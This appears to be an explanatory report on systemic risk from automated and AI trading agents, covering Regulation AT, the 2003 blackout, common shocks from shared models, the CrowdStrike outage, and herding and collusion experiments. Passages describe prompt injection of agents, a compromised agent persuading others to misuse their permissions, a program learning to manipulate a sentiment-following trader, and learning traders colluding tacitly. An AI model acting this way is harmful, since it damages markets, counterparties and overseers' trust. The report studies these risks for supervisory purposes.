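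In 2015, the CFTC proposed a more ambitious rule for futures markets, Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. Faegre Drinker's *CFTC Withdraws Regulation AT and Proposes New Electronic Trading Risk Principles* traces the effort to the Flash Crash and Knight, which led the agency to publish more than 120 questions about automated trading in 2013. Existing rules mostly covered firms that held customers' money or brought buyers and sellers together, but Regulation AT would also have covered firms that traded only for themselves, based on how they traded.

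The proposed rule had three main parts, which the CFTC later summarised in its withdrawal notice, *Regulation Automated Trading* (CFTC, 2020). Some algorithmic traders would have had to register with the agency. They would also have had to hand over their source code without a subpoena. Finally, traders, their brokers and the exchanges would each have had to run prescribed checks on orders.

Trading firms objected to all of it. Their strongest objection was probably about source code, which may be the most valuable thing a trading firm owns and could ruin the firm if it leaked from a government computer. Critics also argued that three layers of checks would duplicate each other and that the benefits did not justify the cost. The CFTC received 54 letters on the first version and another 19 after a public meeting, all 19 expressing concern. In November 2016 it offered a revised version with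 two layers of checks, which didn't satisfy the industry either.

In June 2020 the CFTC's commissioners voted three to two to withdraw the proposal. In the notice, the agency specifically rejected registering new classes of traders and demanding code without a subpoena. The commissioners voted four to one to propose a set of principles for futures exchanges instead, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Cancels and Replaces Proposed Regulation AT*, which described the change as a move away from direct federal oversight. Exchanges would have to make rules to prevent disruptions, check orders before execution and report serious disruptions to the agency. Mondaq's *CFTC Considers New Approach to Regulation of Electronic Trading* noted that the principles did not single out algorithmic trading. The CFTC adopted them that December.

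Regulation AT never took effect, so nobody knows whether it would have worked or what it would have cost. Futures markets have not had another Flash Crash since, which weakens the case that registration was urgent, but such events are too rare for this to settle the question. Some of the proposal would also fit AI badly. An inspector can read the source code of a rule-based algorithm and find an instruction to sell 9% of volume at any price. But a language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set in training, so an inspector would learn little from its source code about what it will do in a falling market.

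### The blackout of August 2003

An automation failure in the power grid was far more costly. On August 14, 2003, about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario lost electricity, some of them for four days. It was the largest blackout in North American history, according to *Task Force Releases Report on Reducing Power Outage Risk* (2004). The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) cites estimates that the blackout cost the United States alone $4 billion to $10 billion.

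The trouble began at FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio. Its control room relied on software that sounded an alarm and displayed a message when a line failed or a voltage went out of range. Shortly after 2:14 p.m. the alarm program stalled while processing an event. FirstEnergy's system had no alert for a failure of the alarm program, so nothing showed that it had stopped. Engineers later traced the stall to a rare timing error in the code.

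Unprocessed data built up, and at 2:41 the main server running the program failed. The system switched to a backup as designed, but it transferred the program in its stalled state, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. FirstEnergy's computer staff received automatic pages about both servers and restarted the first one. They did not tell the control room or check with it that the alarms were working again.

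The operators therefore took the silence to mean that all was well. Over the next hour three high-voltage lines failed:

| Time | Line | Load, as a share of its emergency limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3:05 p.m. | Harding–Chamberlin | 44% |
| 3:32 p.m. | Hanna–Juniper | 88% |
| 3:41 p.m. | Star–South Canton | 93% |

Each line had failed after touching a tree that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall, and none was overloaded. But each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Neighbouring utilities and the regional grid coordinator called to ask about the failures, but FirstEnergy's operators saw nothing wrong on their screens and assumed the problem was on someone else's network. At 3:42 one operator told the computer staff, "I think we've got something seriously sick."

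By then smaller lines around Akron and Cleveland were overloading. The Task Force calculated that the operators could still have averted the wider blackout by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand in the area, about 2.5% of what was eventually lost. They did not, and FirstEnergy had no equipment to do it automatically. At 4:05:57 p.m. a fourth major line, Sammis–Star, disconnected under the strain.

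After that, people could do nothing to stop the blackout from spreading. Protective relays on other lines registered high current and low voltage, as they would in a short circuit, and opened their breakers. The power moved to other lines, whose relays did the same. Within seven minutes, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. Most of the relays were working as their owners had set them, to protect particular equipment, but nobody had coordinated the settings to keep the whole grid running. The blackout stopped where the network was dense enough to absorb the surges.

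The alarm program only informed the operators, who made all the decisions about the grid, yet its failure helped to black out a large part of the continent. A rule that a person must approve every action would not have helped, because the operators didn't know that any action was needed. This matters for AI systems that advise control rooms. They might fail differently, by giving a plausible but wrong description of the grid, which operators might find harder to notice than missing alarms. An AI adviser might also have helped in 2003, because FirstEnergy received enough clues by telephone that a system able to put them together could have recognised the problem within the hour.

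### How grid rules became mandatory

The Task Force listed seven violations of the industry's reliability rules, several by FirstEnergy and the rest by the regional coordinators. Nobody could fine them, because NERC, which wrote the rules, was then a voluntary industry council with no enforcement power. The Task Force also thought NERC was not independent enough of the utilities to write strong rules. Some rules were vague, and none covered trees. The Task Force's first recommendation was to make compliance mandatory, with substantial penalties. It also wanted regulators to approve funding that would make NERC independent of the companies it oversaw, according to the press release quoted in *Final Blackout Report Released Today*.

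An Energy Department task force had recommended mandatory rules in 1998, and a bill was already before Congress when the blackout happened. The blackout prompted Congress to pass it as part of the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The Act required the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to certify one organisation to write and enforce reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, and FERC chose NERC in 2006. The first 83 mandatory standards took effect in June 2007, almost four years after the blackout.

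Committees of industry experts draft each reliability standard, and companies in the industry vote on it. NERC then sends it to FERC, which can approve it, return it or order NERC to address a particular problem, but cannot write a standard itself. NERC and its regional bodies inspect utilities and propose penalties, which FERC can review. The Act allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, a limit since raised for inflation. States may add their own reliability rules if these do not conflict with the federal ones, so the federal standards are mostly a minimum. The law covers Texas, whose grid is otherwise largely outside FERC's authority, but does not cover local distribution lines.

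FirstEnergy owed nothing for breaking the rules in 2003, but Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout. NERC also wrote a standard for keeping trees away from major lines, and outages from trees growing into them have become rare. This is the clearest success, since the problem was specific and an inspector can measure the gap between a branch and a wire. The software problem took much longer to address, and a standard requiring control rooms to have a warning for failed alarms took effect only in April 2018.

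North America has not had a blackout as large as the 2003 one since, but this is limited evidence that mandatory rules work, because the Northeast also went from 1965 to 2003 without a comparable blackout, before any rule was mandatory. Serious failures have also continued. In September 2011, the loss of a single line in Arizona set off a cascade that cut power to about 2.7 million customers in eleven minutes. Federal investigators again found that operators could not see conditions outside their own networks well.

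Texas comes closest to offering a comparison between voluntary and mandatory rules. Cold weather shut down power plants there in February 2011, and FERC and NERC staff recommended that owners protect their plants against freezing. NERC turned the advice into a voluntary guideline. In February 2021, a worse freeze disabled many plants that still lacked protection. More than 4.5 million people lost power, and more than 200 died. Mandatory federal standards for cold weather took effect in 2023. The enforcement system did not help while the relevant standard was optional, and the standard stayed optional for so long partly because the industry helps write standards.

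NERC and its regional bodies together now cost roughly $250 million a year, which electricity customers pay through their bills. Preventing one blackout like that of 2003 would save enough to fund them for 16 to 40 years, or longer if the damage is adjusted for inflation. The $250 million excludes what utilities spend on staff, equipment and records to comply, which is probably much more.

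## Why could many AI agents fail at the same time?

When Knight Capital's router malfunctioned in 2012, the rest of the stock market kept working because other brokers ran different software. Firms that use AI agents may lack this protection if many of them rely on the same AI model. One flaw could then disrupt all of them at once, even if each firm manages its own risks carefully.

Economists use the term "common shock" for one fault that hits many firms at once because they depend on the same thing. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee (2026) worked out how common shocks would affect a large population of AI agents. They don't speak for the Fed, and they chose the numbers in their examples to illustrate the mathematics, not as forecasts.

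### The expected harm from one agent

A bank estimates its expected loss on a loan by multiplying three numbers: the chance that the borrower defaults, the share of the debt it would not recover, and the amount owed. Nagaraj and Lee adapt this to an AI agent:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

The probability that an agent goes wrong depends on how many steps it takes between human checks. If each step has a chance h of going wrong, the chance that at least one of T steps goes wrong is 1 − (1 − h)^T. When h is one in a thousand, that chance is 1.2% if someone checks the agent after 12 steps and 11% if it runs for 120 steps.

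Severity depends on how much of the damage people can undo. If a bank's staff catch 80% of an agent's wrong payments and get the money back in 90% of those cases, the bank recovers 72% of the money and loses 28%. Reach is how much the agent can affect, such as the number of accounts it can open or the money it can move. If it can move $10 million, the expected harm from the 12-step agent is 1.2% × 28% × $10 million, or a little over $33,000.

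Multiplying averages like this underestimates the loss if the three numbers rise together, as they would in an attack. Someone who tricks an agent with hidden instructions makes harmful actions more likely, may delete the records that would reveal them, and may gain access to more accounts. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 sessions of a customer-service agent, with attacks in 3% of them. Multiplying the averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true average was $1,775. Attacks accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions.

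### One hundred firms

A supervisor could know the expected harm from every agent in the country and still not know whether the agents would fail together. Suppose N firms each run an agent, and each agent has a chance p of failing in a given year. Let r be the correlation between any two of them, which is 0 if their failures are unrelated and 1 if they always fail together. The variance of the share that fails, which measures how far that share tends to stray from its average, is

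p(1 − p)[r + (1 − r)/N]

The formula follows from counting each firm as 1 if its agent fails and 0 if it doesn't. Each firm's result has a variance of p(1 − p), and each pair of firms has a covariance of r × p(1 − p). The variance of the average is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N².

As N grows, (1 − r)/N shrinks towards zero but r stays the same. If p is 1% and failures are independent, going from 100 firms to 10,000 cuts the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) from 1.0 percentage point to 0.1. With a correlation of only 0.1, the same change cuts it from 3.3 points to 3.1, so almost all of the benefit of having more firms is lost.

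The table below shows the difference in the chance of a disaster for 100 firms whose agents each have a 1% chance of failing in a year. The average is one failure a year in every row. Firms that use the same model are assumed to all fail when that model fails.

| Arrangement | At least 10 firms fail | At least 50 fail | All 100 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent fails independently | 1 in 13 million | Practically zero | Practically zero |
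| Ten models, with ten firms on each | 9.6% | 1 in 41 million | Practically zero |
| Two models, with fifty firms on each | 2% | 2% | 0.01% |
| One model for all | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Using more models makes it more likely that some group of firms will fail, but less likely that all of them will fail at once. Whether two models are better than one therefore depends on how well the economy could cope with losing half the firms. If losing fifty banks would be nearly as bad as losing a hundred, a second model could make things worse.

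Total failure can be a serious danger even when the correlation between agents' failures is low. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. In 10% of years they either all fail or all keep working, and in the other 90% they fail independently. The correlation is then 0.1, and the chance that all 100 fail is 0.1% a year. This is about 13,000 times the chance that ten or more would fail if failures were always independent.

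A shared fault would also probably stay hidden for years. Over twenty years, 100 independent agents would produce about twenty failures, and regulators could learn from each one. If all the agents shared one fault, there would be an 82% chance of no failures in that time. A long period without failures is therefore weak evidence that a widely used model is safe.

### A loss floor that more firms cannot lower

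Bank supervisors care more about losses in bad times than about average losses. One common measure is expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. Nagaraj and Lee use it to show that when a common shock affects a group of agents, the group's losses can't fall below a certain level, no matter how large the group is.

In their example, ordinary errors cause an average of 0.15 units of harm per agent. A common shock occurs in 3% of periods and adds 1 unit of harm to every agent. The expected harm per agent is therefore 0.15 + 3% × 1 = 0.18. In a very large group, the ordinary errors average out to almost exactly 0.15 per agent in every period. But the shock occurs in three of the five worst periods in every hundred, so the average harm in those five is 0.15 + 3/5 × 1 = 0.75, about four times the expected harm. Without the shock, the average for the five worst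 periods would fall to 0.15 as the group grew.

The general formula for the floor is Mp/(1 − τ) + μ, where M is the size of the shock, p is its probability, μ is the average cost of ordinary errors and τ marks where the worst cases begin (0.95 here). It applies when p is at most 1 − τ, the share of outcomes counted as worst cases. The floor does not depend on the number of agents. When Nagaraj and Lee simulated the example with 2,048 agents, they got 0.752.

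Nagaraj and Lee also ran a simulation in dollars, in which a single agent needed a reserve of $2,245 against its recoverable losses at a 99% safety level. In a group of 256, each agent needed only $153 if the agents were independent, but $782 if they all shared one model. Even with a shared model, the reserve per agent was about two-thirds lower than for a single agent, so Nagaraj and Lee overstate their result when they describe such a group as getting essentially no benefit from diversification. If a firm or its supervisor wrongly assumes the agents are independent, the firm could hold $153 per agent when it needs about five times as much.

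Using several models lowers the floor, but lowering it substantially takes many. Suppose half the agents in the 0.75 example moved to a second model with an independent 3% chance of a shock. The floor would fall only to about 0.66, because the worst 5% of periods would almost always include a failure of one model or the other. With ten unrelated models, it would be about 0.32. Nagaraj and Lee argue that if the harm is irreversible, monitoring agents as they run cannot lower the floor, a claim discussed later along with shutdown switches.

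Agents that run on entirely different models could still fail together if they copied each other more in a crisis. This is a form of herding, which the next section covers.

### Why so many firms depend on the same suppliers

The number of unrelated models depends mostly on the AI industry. Few companies can afford to build a leading model, and Cecchetti and colleagues report that thousands of companies use AI that traces back to a very small number of providers. They cite an estimate that ChatGPT has more than 60% of generative AI subscriptions.

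Suppliers of computing power are more concentrated than suppliers of models. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, the top three cloud companies made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, compared with 44% for the top three model suppliers. Two banks could choose different models and still lose both at once if the models run in the same data centres. In October 2025, a bug in software that automatically manages internet addresses disrupted Amazon's cloud region in Virginia for about 15 hours. The outage caused problems for the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, the payment app Venmo and Britain's Lloyds Bank.

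Financial firms' risk estimates moved together even before AI. Cecchetti and colleagues find this unsurprising, because risk managers learn the same theory from the same textbooks. They also report that the top four providers of financial risk management systems have more than half the market. Different AI models may likewise make similar errors, because their developers train them on much of the same text. A system with many AI suppliers could therefore be less diverse than it looks.

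A fault in the model itself, such as a bad update, is the most obvious kind of common shock. There are others:

- An attacker might find a form of words that gets past the safeguards of every agent built on the model. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a popular model is an attractive target, because the reward for breaking it grows with the number of firms using it.
- Firms might discover a flaw and all stop using the model at once. Cecchetti and colleagues note that people tend to abandon algorithms quickly after seeing them make mistakes. Each firm would be acting sensibly, much as traders did when they withdrew during the Flash Crash, but together they might leave customers with nobody to process their payments.
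- A court might order a supplier to withdraw a model, for example because the supplier trained it on copyrighted work without permission.

Ordinary bank stress tests are likely to miss these dangers. They often examine which banks owe each other money, but two banks with no financial connection could have the same AI supplier. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that tests based on these debts do a poor job of capturing simultaneous failures from a shared model.

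### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The clearest recent example of a common shock came from conventional software. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that watches computers for signs of an attack. On July 19, 2024, the company sent customers' Windows computers a routine update to help Falcon recognise new attack methods, and the computers crashed.

The cause was a mismatch between one part of the program, which expected 21 pieces of information, and another, which supplied only 20. Cyber Security News' *CrowdStrike Publishes Technical Root Cause Analysis of Faulty Falcon Update* explains that testing missed this partly because early versions accepted any value for the 21st item. The July update was the first to require a specific value. When the program tried to read that value, it read past the end of its data, which CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* identifies as the cause of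 the crash in the core of Windows.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then the update had disabled about 8.5 million devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Many could not stay on long enough to download a fix, so staff had to go from machine to machine. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that the number of Windows computers running Falcon that were online did not return to about 99% of its usual level until July 29.

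The outage grounded flights, forced broadcasters off air and cut customers off from healthcare and banking, Insurance Journal (2024) reported. Yet Microsoft estimated that it affected less than 1% of Windows machines, and attributed the wider harm to CrowdStrike's popularity with businesses that run critical services. The variance formula above gives every firm the same weight, so it would understate the danger of a fault like this. A model with a small share of the market could still be a systemic risk if its users included most of the large payment banks.

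The CrowdStrike outage is a better example of a common shock than of a service with too few alternative suppliers, which is how Cecchetti and colleagues use it. The update broke the computers directly, so a contract with a second security company would not have restarted them.

The case also shows that a customer's own caution may not help much. Some customers had set Falcon to stay a version or two behind to avoid untested software, but their computers crashed too, because that setting did not apply to this type of update. CrowdStrike had sent the file to all its customers at once, and has since begun releasing such updates in stages. If a supplier starts with 1% of its customers and waits a few hours, a fault that appears in that time will affect only that 1%.

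An AI supplier could reverse a bad update more easily than CrowdStrike could. Firms mostly use the leading models over the internet from the supplier's own data centres, so the supplier could restore the old version for everyone without anyone visiting a machine. But a crashed computer is obvious and does nothing further, while an agent with a bad update might keep working and send payments that looked normal. A staged release would not catch the problem if it took weeks to appear, and restoring the old model would not recover the money already sent.

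### When one agent's failure spreads to others

Every computer in the CrowdStrike outage crashed because of the same file, and none of them infected another. AI agents could also pass failures to each other, since firms are starting to let them share passwords and documents, use each other as tools and exchange instructions. To study this, Nagaraj and Lee use a threshold from the mathematics of epidemics. If each agent is linked to c others on average, and a compromised agent has probability q of compromising each one, it will compromise β = c × q others on average.

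Suppose each agent has eight links and a 10% chance of passing a failure along each of them. One compromised agent then leads to 0.8 more on average (β = 0.8), those lead to 0.64 more, and so on. The total, including the first, averages five, even in a network of a million agents.

If the chance rises to 15%, β is 1.2 and each round tends to be larger than the last. Many outbreaks still die out early by luck, but a single failure has a 31% chance of starting one that reaches about 31% of all the agents. (The two percentages match because both are the solution S of S = 1 − e^(−βS).) At a β of 2, a large outbreak reaches about 80% of the agents. Near the threshold of β = 1, a small change in how agents connect can turn a local problem into a widespread one.

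A network's designers can lower β by removing links or by using different models, so an attack that works on one agent fails on the next. They can also divide the agents into isolated groups. With a β of 2 and four groups, an outbreak that starts in one place can reach only 20% of the agents instead of 80%. This protects well against accidents, which usually start in one place, but an attacker could start an outbreak in every group and reach 80% again.

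Failures can also spread between agents through ordinary language, a route that older software did not have. A compromised agent can ask another agent to do something harmful and give a plausible reason. The second agent has no technical fault and uses its own legitimate permissions. Nagaraj and Lee add the effect of this persuasion to that of technical links. If technical links give a β of 0.8 and persuasion adds 0.4, the total is 1.2, and the failure can spread widely. A bank's security team might measure only the 0.8 and conclude that the network was safe.

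The sum assumes that an agent persuaded to misbehave can also spread the technical fault. If it can only pass on the persuasion, the test is whether either route exceeds 1 by itself, and in this example neither does. Nagaraj and Lee recommend using the sum because it gives an earlier warning.

The exact threshold also depends on the assumption that agents are linked at random, but real payment networks have hubs. Nagaraj and Lee cite an estimate that a cyberattack on the most active American banks would affect about a third of the wholesale payment network by value. Failures spread more easily through a network with hubs than through a random one with the same number of links, so a supervisor who used the average number of links would probably underestimate the danger. Nobody has good measurements of q for agents in real firms, so the threshold is more useful for deciding what to measure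 than for predicting an outbreak.

### How likely is a shared failure?

The loss floor is a mathematical result that holds whenever its assumptions do, and the main assumption is that a shock exists that harms the agents together. If one does, it is almost obvious that adding more agents will not help. The result's practical importance depends on how often such shocks happen and how many agents each one hits, and Nagaraj and Lee say they have not estimated either. They note that a group of agents may have experienced only one such event in its history, or none.

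The gap between the floor and the expected loss depends heavily on how often shocks occur. In the example, a shock occurs in 3% of periods, and the floor is 0.57 above the expected loss. If a shock occurred in 0.1% of periods, the floor would still exist, but the gap would be about 0.02 and few supervisors would worry about it.

Firms also adapt the models they buy. Two banks may give their agents different instructions, data and tools, or run different versions of the same model. A flaw might then affect a third of the agents instead of all of them, which would lower the floor from 0.75 to 0.35. Gong similarly argues that the risk to the financial system depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how firms distribute, connect and govern their agents.

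Firms that use the same supplier often change parts of the product, which is a strong objection to treating them as one unit. The objection is weaker when the flaw is in a part that firms don't change, as it was with CrowdStrike, whose customers had very different businesses and settings. A bank's own instructions will not necessarily remove a weakness that the developer trained into the model. Fixed limits outside the model, such as a maximum payment size, offer better protection.

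Most AI in finance still has little control, so if a shared model failed tomorrow, many banks would lose their chatbots and document tools, and work would be slower and more frustrating that day. The danger is therefore mostly in the future, and its size will depend on how much authority firms give to agents that share a model.

### One good model or many poor ones

In the comparisons so far, every model has had the same chance of failing. In practice, a model with thousands of customers may be much safer than one that a small bank builds for itself, because its developer can afford more testing and many users report its faults. Forcing firms to use different models could push some onto worse ones.

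Suppose 100 firms could either each build their own agent, with a 5% chance of failing in a year, or all use a shared model with a 0.5% chance. If the separate agents fail independently, five fail in an average year, and the chance that twenty or more fail in the same year is about one in ten million. With the shared model, the average drops to half a failure a year, but the chance that all 100 firms' agents fail together is one in 200.

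If 100 AI agents share a model, they could all fail at once, but the shared model might fail only one-tenth as often as separate models would. If the harm simply added up, the shared model would do one-tenth as much harm. It is worse only if 100 failures at once do more than ten times as much harm as 100 failures at different times. In general, a shared model is worth having unless simultaneous failure increases the harm by a larger factor than the shared model reduces the failure rate.

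Simultaneous failure probably makes little difference for a tool that summarises documents, because each bank's staff can read the documents themselves for a day, whether or not other banks are doing the same. It matters more for payments. When one bank cannot pay, other banks can usually wait for the money or borrow, and the central bank can lend to the one in trouble. If most large banks stopped paying on the same afternoon, few healthy banks would be left to borrow from, and firms everywhere might be unable to pay wages and suppliers. The harm per bank could easily be more than ten times greater than if one bank failed alone.

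A bank choosing a model has good reason to compare failure rates, but less reason to consider what happens if its competitors fail on the same day, because other people bear much of that harm. Nagaraj and Lee argue that firms will therefore spend too little on preventing shared failures, which is one argument for federal oversight.

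## Do AI traders herd or collude in experiments?

AI agents can also act alike when nothing has malfunctioned. Traders herd when they follow each other or the same signal, and they collude when they hold back from competing so that all of them earn more. Researchers have tested AI for both in simulated markets. Language models copied other traders less than people did, but they reacted alike to the same news, even when it was false. Simpler learning programs earned collusive profits without communicating with each other. Nobody has tested which kind of herding would dominate in live markets, according to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026).

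### A herding experiment first run on people

In 2009 the economists Cipriani and Guarino published an experiment in which 32 finance professionals in London traded an imaginary asset in groups of eight. The asset was worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability, and its price started at 50. Each trader's only private information was a white or blue signal about the asset's value, which was right 70% of the time. One person traded in each round, and everyone saw the trade and the new price. Before each round, all the participants stated what they would do on either signal. Someone who would buy on both signals after a run of purchases was ignoring their own information, and so was herding.

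In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025), both economists in the Federal Reserve System, replaced the people with language models. They tested four models: two versions of Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro. All eight agents in a session ran on the same model with the same instructions, but each acted on its own signal.

The experiment had two versions. In the fast-price version, everyone knew that the asset's value had changed, so one purchase moved the price from 50 to 70. Traders always did best by following their own signals. In the slow-price version, the program set prices as if there were only a 15% chance that the value had changed, so one purchase moved the price only to 54. The traders knew it had changed, so after several purchases the asset could be underpriced even in the view of a trader with an unfavorable signal. Herding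 was then the most profitable choice.

| Share of decisions | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fast prices: followed own signal | 46% | 61% |
| Fast prices: herded | 5% | 0% |
| Fast prices: traded against the crowd | 9% | 9% |
| Slow prices: followed own signal | 51% | 97% |
| Slow prices: herded | 6% | 0% |
| Slow prices: traded against the crowd | 2% | 0% |

The AI figures are averages across models that differed a lot. With fast prices, Llama 3 followed its signal in 98% of decisions and Nova Pro in 38%, though Nova Pro never herded and mostly declined to trade on one of the two signals.

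The models' explanations suggest that they avoided herding partly by overlooking useful evidence. In one slow-price session, the record showed four purchases and one sale, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 70 on a good signal and 30 on a bad one, which is correct only for someone who has seen no trades. The earlier trades raised those values to 96 and 83, so buying was right on either signal. The same mistake explains the trades against the crowd. After four sales had helped push the price down to about 16, two agents were willing to buy even on a bad signal, because they still valued the asset at 30. Such trades would slow a justified fall in price as well as a bubble.

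Hansen and Lee then told the agents when herding was the best choice, to roughly imitate how a trading firm would tune them. In the slow-price version, the agents now herded in 47% of decisions, and their average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of play money. Herding was also the best choice more often, in 82% of decisions, up from 37%, probably because each copied trade made the record more one-sided. The models' reluctance to herd therefore depended on their instructions, and a firm that wants higher profits has a reason to change those instructions.

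Labels also affected how the models traded. When red meant good news and green meant bad, Claude 3.5 traded the wrong way in every decision, and Llama 3 sometimes herded. The newer Claude 3.7 had no trouble, so this weakness may already have faded.

### Why shared news matters more than copying

In the slow-price version, three of the four models followed their signal every time. If all eight agents had received the same white signal, all eight would have bought, moving together like a herd without copying one another. Real traders read many of the same headlines, so the experiment leaves out an important way for them to act alike.

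Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested whether language models trade alike. They gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, five times each. The scenarios varied in the gap between the asset's price and its value, recent price movements and analysts' views. The researchers then removed the part of each model's trades that the price gap explained, and measured how closely the remainders matched. Pairs of models that were more capable on general tests traded more alike. Whether the same company had made both models had no statistically significant effect.

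If that is right, buying models from different companies protects less than it seems to. Averaging over the models could remove only about half of the variance of a single model's leftover behaviour, however many took part. Nagaraj and Lee derived the same kind of floor for common shocks.

The evidence on suppliers is thin, however. The models came from four companies, with at most two from each, so only three of the 21 pairs had the same maker, too few to rule out an effect from sharing one. Weak models may also have matched less because they made more random mistakes. Newer models have since overtaken Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model in the test.

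Ross and colleagues also simulated a market for one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders were AI agents that all used the same model and saw a noisy estimate of the true value. The rest bought and sold at random. As the share of AI agents rose, prices followed the true value more closely. With only AI agents, the average error was between 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model.

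The result reversed when every agent read the same false commentary. In each round, eight messages claimed that the estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high. The average pricing error in markets with only AI agents was then five to seven times as large as in markets with only random traders. Only 42% of orders from agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved the price in the right direction, compared with 100% when the commentary was neutral.

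This test was harsh because the messages were unanimous, never stopped, and told the agents to trade on the lower estimate. It shows that agents which trade well on good information can all trade badly at once on bad information. It doesn't show that AI is easier to fool than people are, because the random traders it was compared with could not read the messages. The *Observability* survey describes other experiments with similar results. In Fin-Bias, language models copied analysts' ratings when the ratings appeared in their input. In another experiment, a trading program that controlled posts on a simulated social feed learned to manipulate a trader that followed market sentiment, which raised the program's profit by about 50%.

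Herding may matter even if AI agents have no authority to trade. Xiaoxue He studies small investors who use generative AI in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*. If these investors get similar answers from the same few chatbots, their mistakes could add up and move prices.

### Bubbles and runs

Experiments on bubbles have had conflicting results. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues adapted a classic experiment in which human traders tend to produce a bubble and then a crash, even though they have enough information to work out the asset's value. Some of their markets used a single language model for every trader, and others mixed several models. The AI traders kept prices near the asset's value, according to Hansen and Lee's summary of the results. But in TwinMarket, a simulation of up to 1,000 AI investors covered in the *Observability* survey, optimism spread among the agents and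 created self-fulfilling bubbles.

One likely reason for the difference is that Henning and colleagues' agents could calculate what the asset was worth. An agent that knows a share will pay out $10 has little reason to buy it at $20 just because others are excited. Real bubbles tend to form when investors can't make this calculation, as with a new technology company.

The choice of models may also matter. *Machine Spirits* (2026) finds that different language models behave very differently, and suggests that earlier experiments may have been calm because their agents varied so little. This seems to conflict with Ross and colleagues' finding that capable models trade alike. The findings could both be true if models differ in general habits, such as order size, but tend to trade in the same direction when they read the same news.

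*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) describes an auction market with only AI traders. Its agents had pronounced behavioural biases and acted on their stated expectations more consistently than people usually do. For example, an agent that thinks a share is overpriced is more likely than a person with the same opinion to sell it. The study proposes that regulators put "cognitive guardrails" into agents' instructions. These might work in an experiment, where one researcher writes all the instructions, but in a real market a firm could profit by removing its guardrails if other firms kept theirs.

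Researchers have studied runs less than trading. In a run, investors or depositors withdraw money because they expect others to do so, and being last is costly. In simulations of investors deciding whether to withdraw, agents that learned by trial and error generally coordinated well but withdrew too much when there was a risk of default. Agents based on language models understood the structure of the problem but held differing beliefs about it, which made them less coordinated and harder to predict. A supervisor therefore needs to know what kind of AI a firm uses and how many firms use it.

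### Two routes to collusion

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), the best-known experiment on collusion, simulated a market in which a few well-informed trading programs learned by trial and error which actions made money, a method called reinforcement learning. The programs could not read instructions or send messages. The other participants were traders who bought and sold at random, investors who ignored short-term news, and a market maker who set the price.

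Well-informed traders can earn more by holding back. Suppose two of them know that a share is worth $10 more than its price, and every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1:

| Shares bought by A | Shares bought by B | Price rise | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,333 | 3,333 | $6.67 | $11,111 | $11,111 |
| 2,500 | 2,500 | $5.00 | $12,500 | $12,500 |
| 3,750 | 2,500 | $6.25 | $14,063 | $9,375 |

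In the top row, both compete, and neither could do better by changing its order while the other's stayed the same. In the middle row, both hold back and earn more, but the price reflects less of what they know. In the bottom row, A can earn even more by buying extra while B holds back, so A is tempted to cheat. Members of human cartels usually deal with this temptation by talking to each other and threatening to punish cheats.

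Dou and colleagues' programs had no way to talk. Each one kept a table of scores, with one score for every order size in every situation. A situation consisted of the last price, the last true value and the current true value. After each trade, the program updated one score:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + ρ × best score in the next situation)

Here α is how quickly old results lose influence on the program's scores, and ρ is how much weight the program gives to future profits. At first, the programs often picked orders at random, but over time they increasingly picked the order with the highest score.

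The trading programs learned to hold back their trading across a wide range of market conditions, and they did so in two ways. Dou and colleagues call one of these "artificial intelligence". It arises when there is little random trading and many investors ignore short-term news, because the last price then shows fairly clearly whether every program held back. The programs learned to place small orders after a moderate price move and large ones after a big move. If one program traded too aggressively, the price jumped and all of them traded aggressively for a while, which cut everyone's profits. This worked like a cartel's punishment, although nobody had designed it and the programs had no information that rivals existed.

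The other route, "artificial stupidity", appears when random trading is heavy or when few investors ignore the news. Suppose a program places a large order and the random traders happen to buy at the same moment. The price jumps and the program loses a lot, so it gives large orders a low score and rarely tries them again. If it had been lucky, it would have repeated the large order until ordinary results corrected the score. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck. Luck affects large orders the most, so all the programs learn to place orders that are too small, and each profits because the others do the same.

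Collusion through punishment and collusion through a learning mistake both made the market less liquid and its prices less accurate, and both grew stronger with fewer informed traders. Less random trading strengthened the first kind but weakened the second, so a change that reduced one could increase the other. The learning mistake also grew when programs forgot old results faster. An inspector might be able to see how fast a program forgets from its settings, but could detect the punishment strategy only from how the program traded.

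Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because Dou and colleagues say there was no agreement, communication or intent. The objection is reasonable for the learning mistake, which Dou and colleagues accept would not count as collusion under a stricter definition from earlier research. It is less persuasive for the punishment strategy, which does what a cartel's threats do. Either way, other investors face the same worse prices. The word matters more in court, because courts applying American competition law look for communication or shared intent, and these programs had neither.

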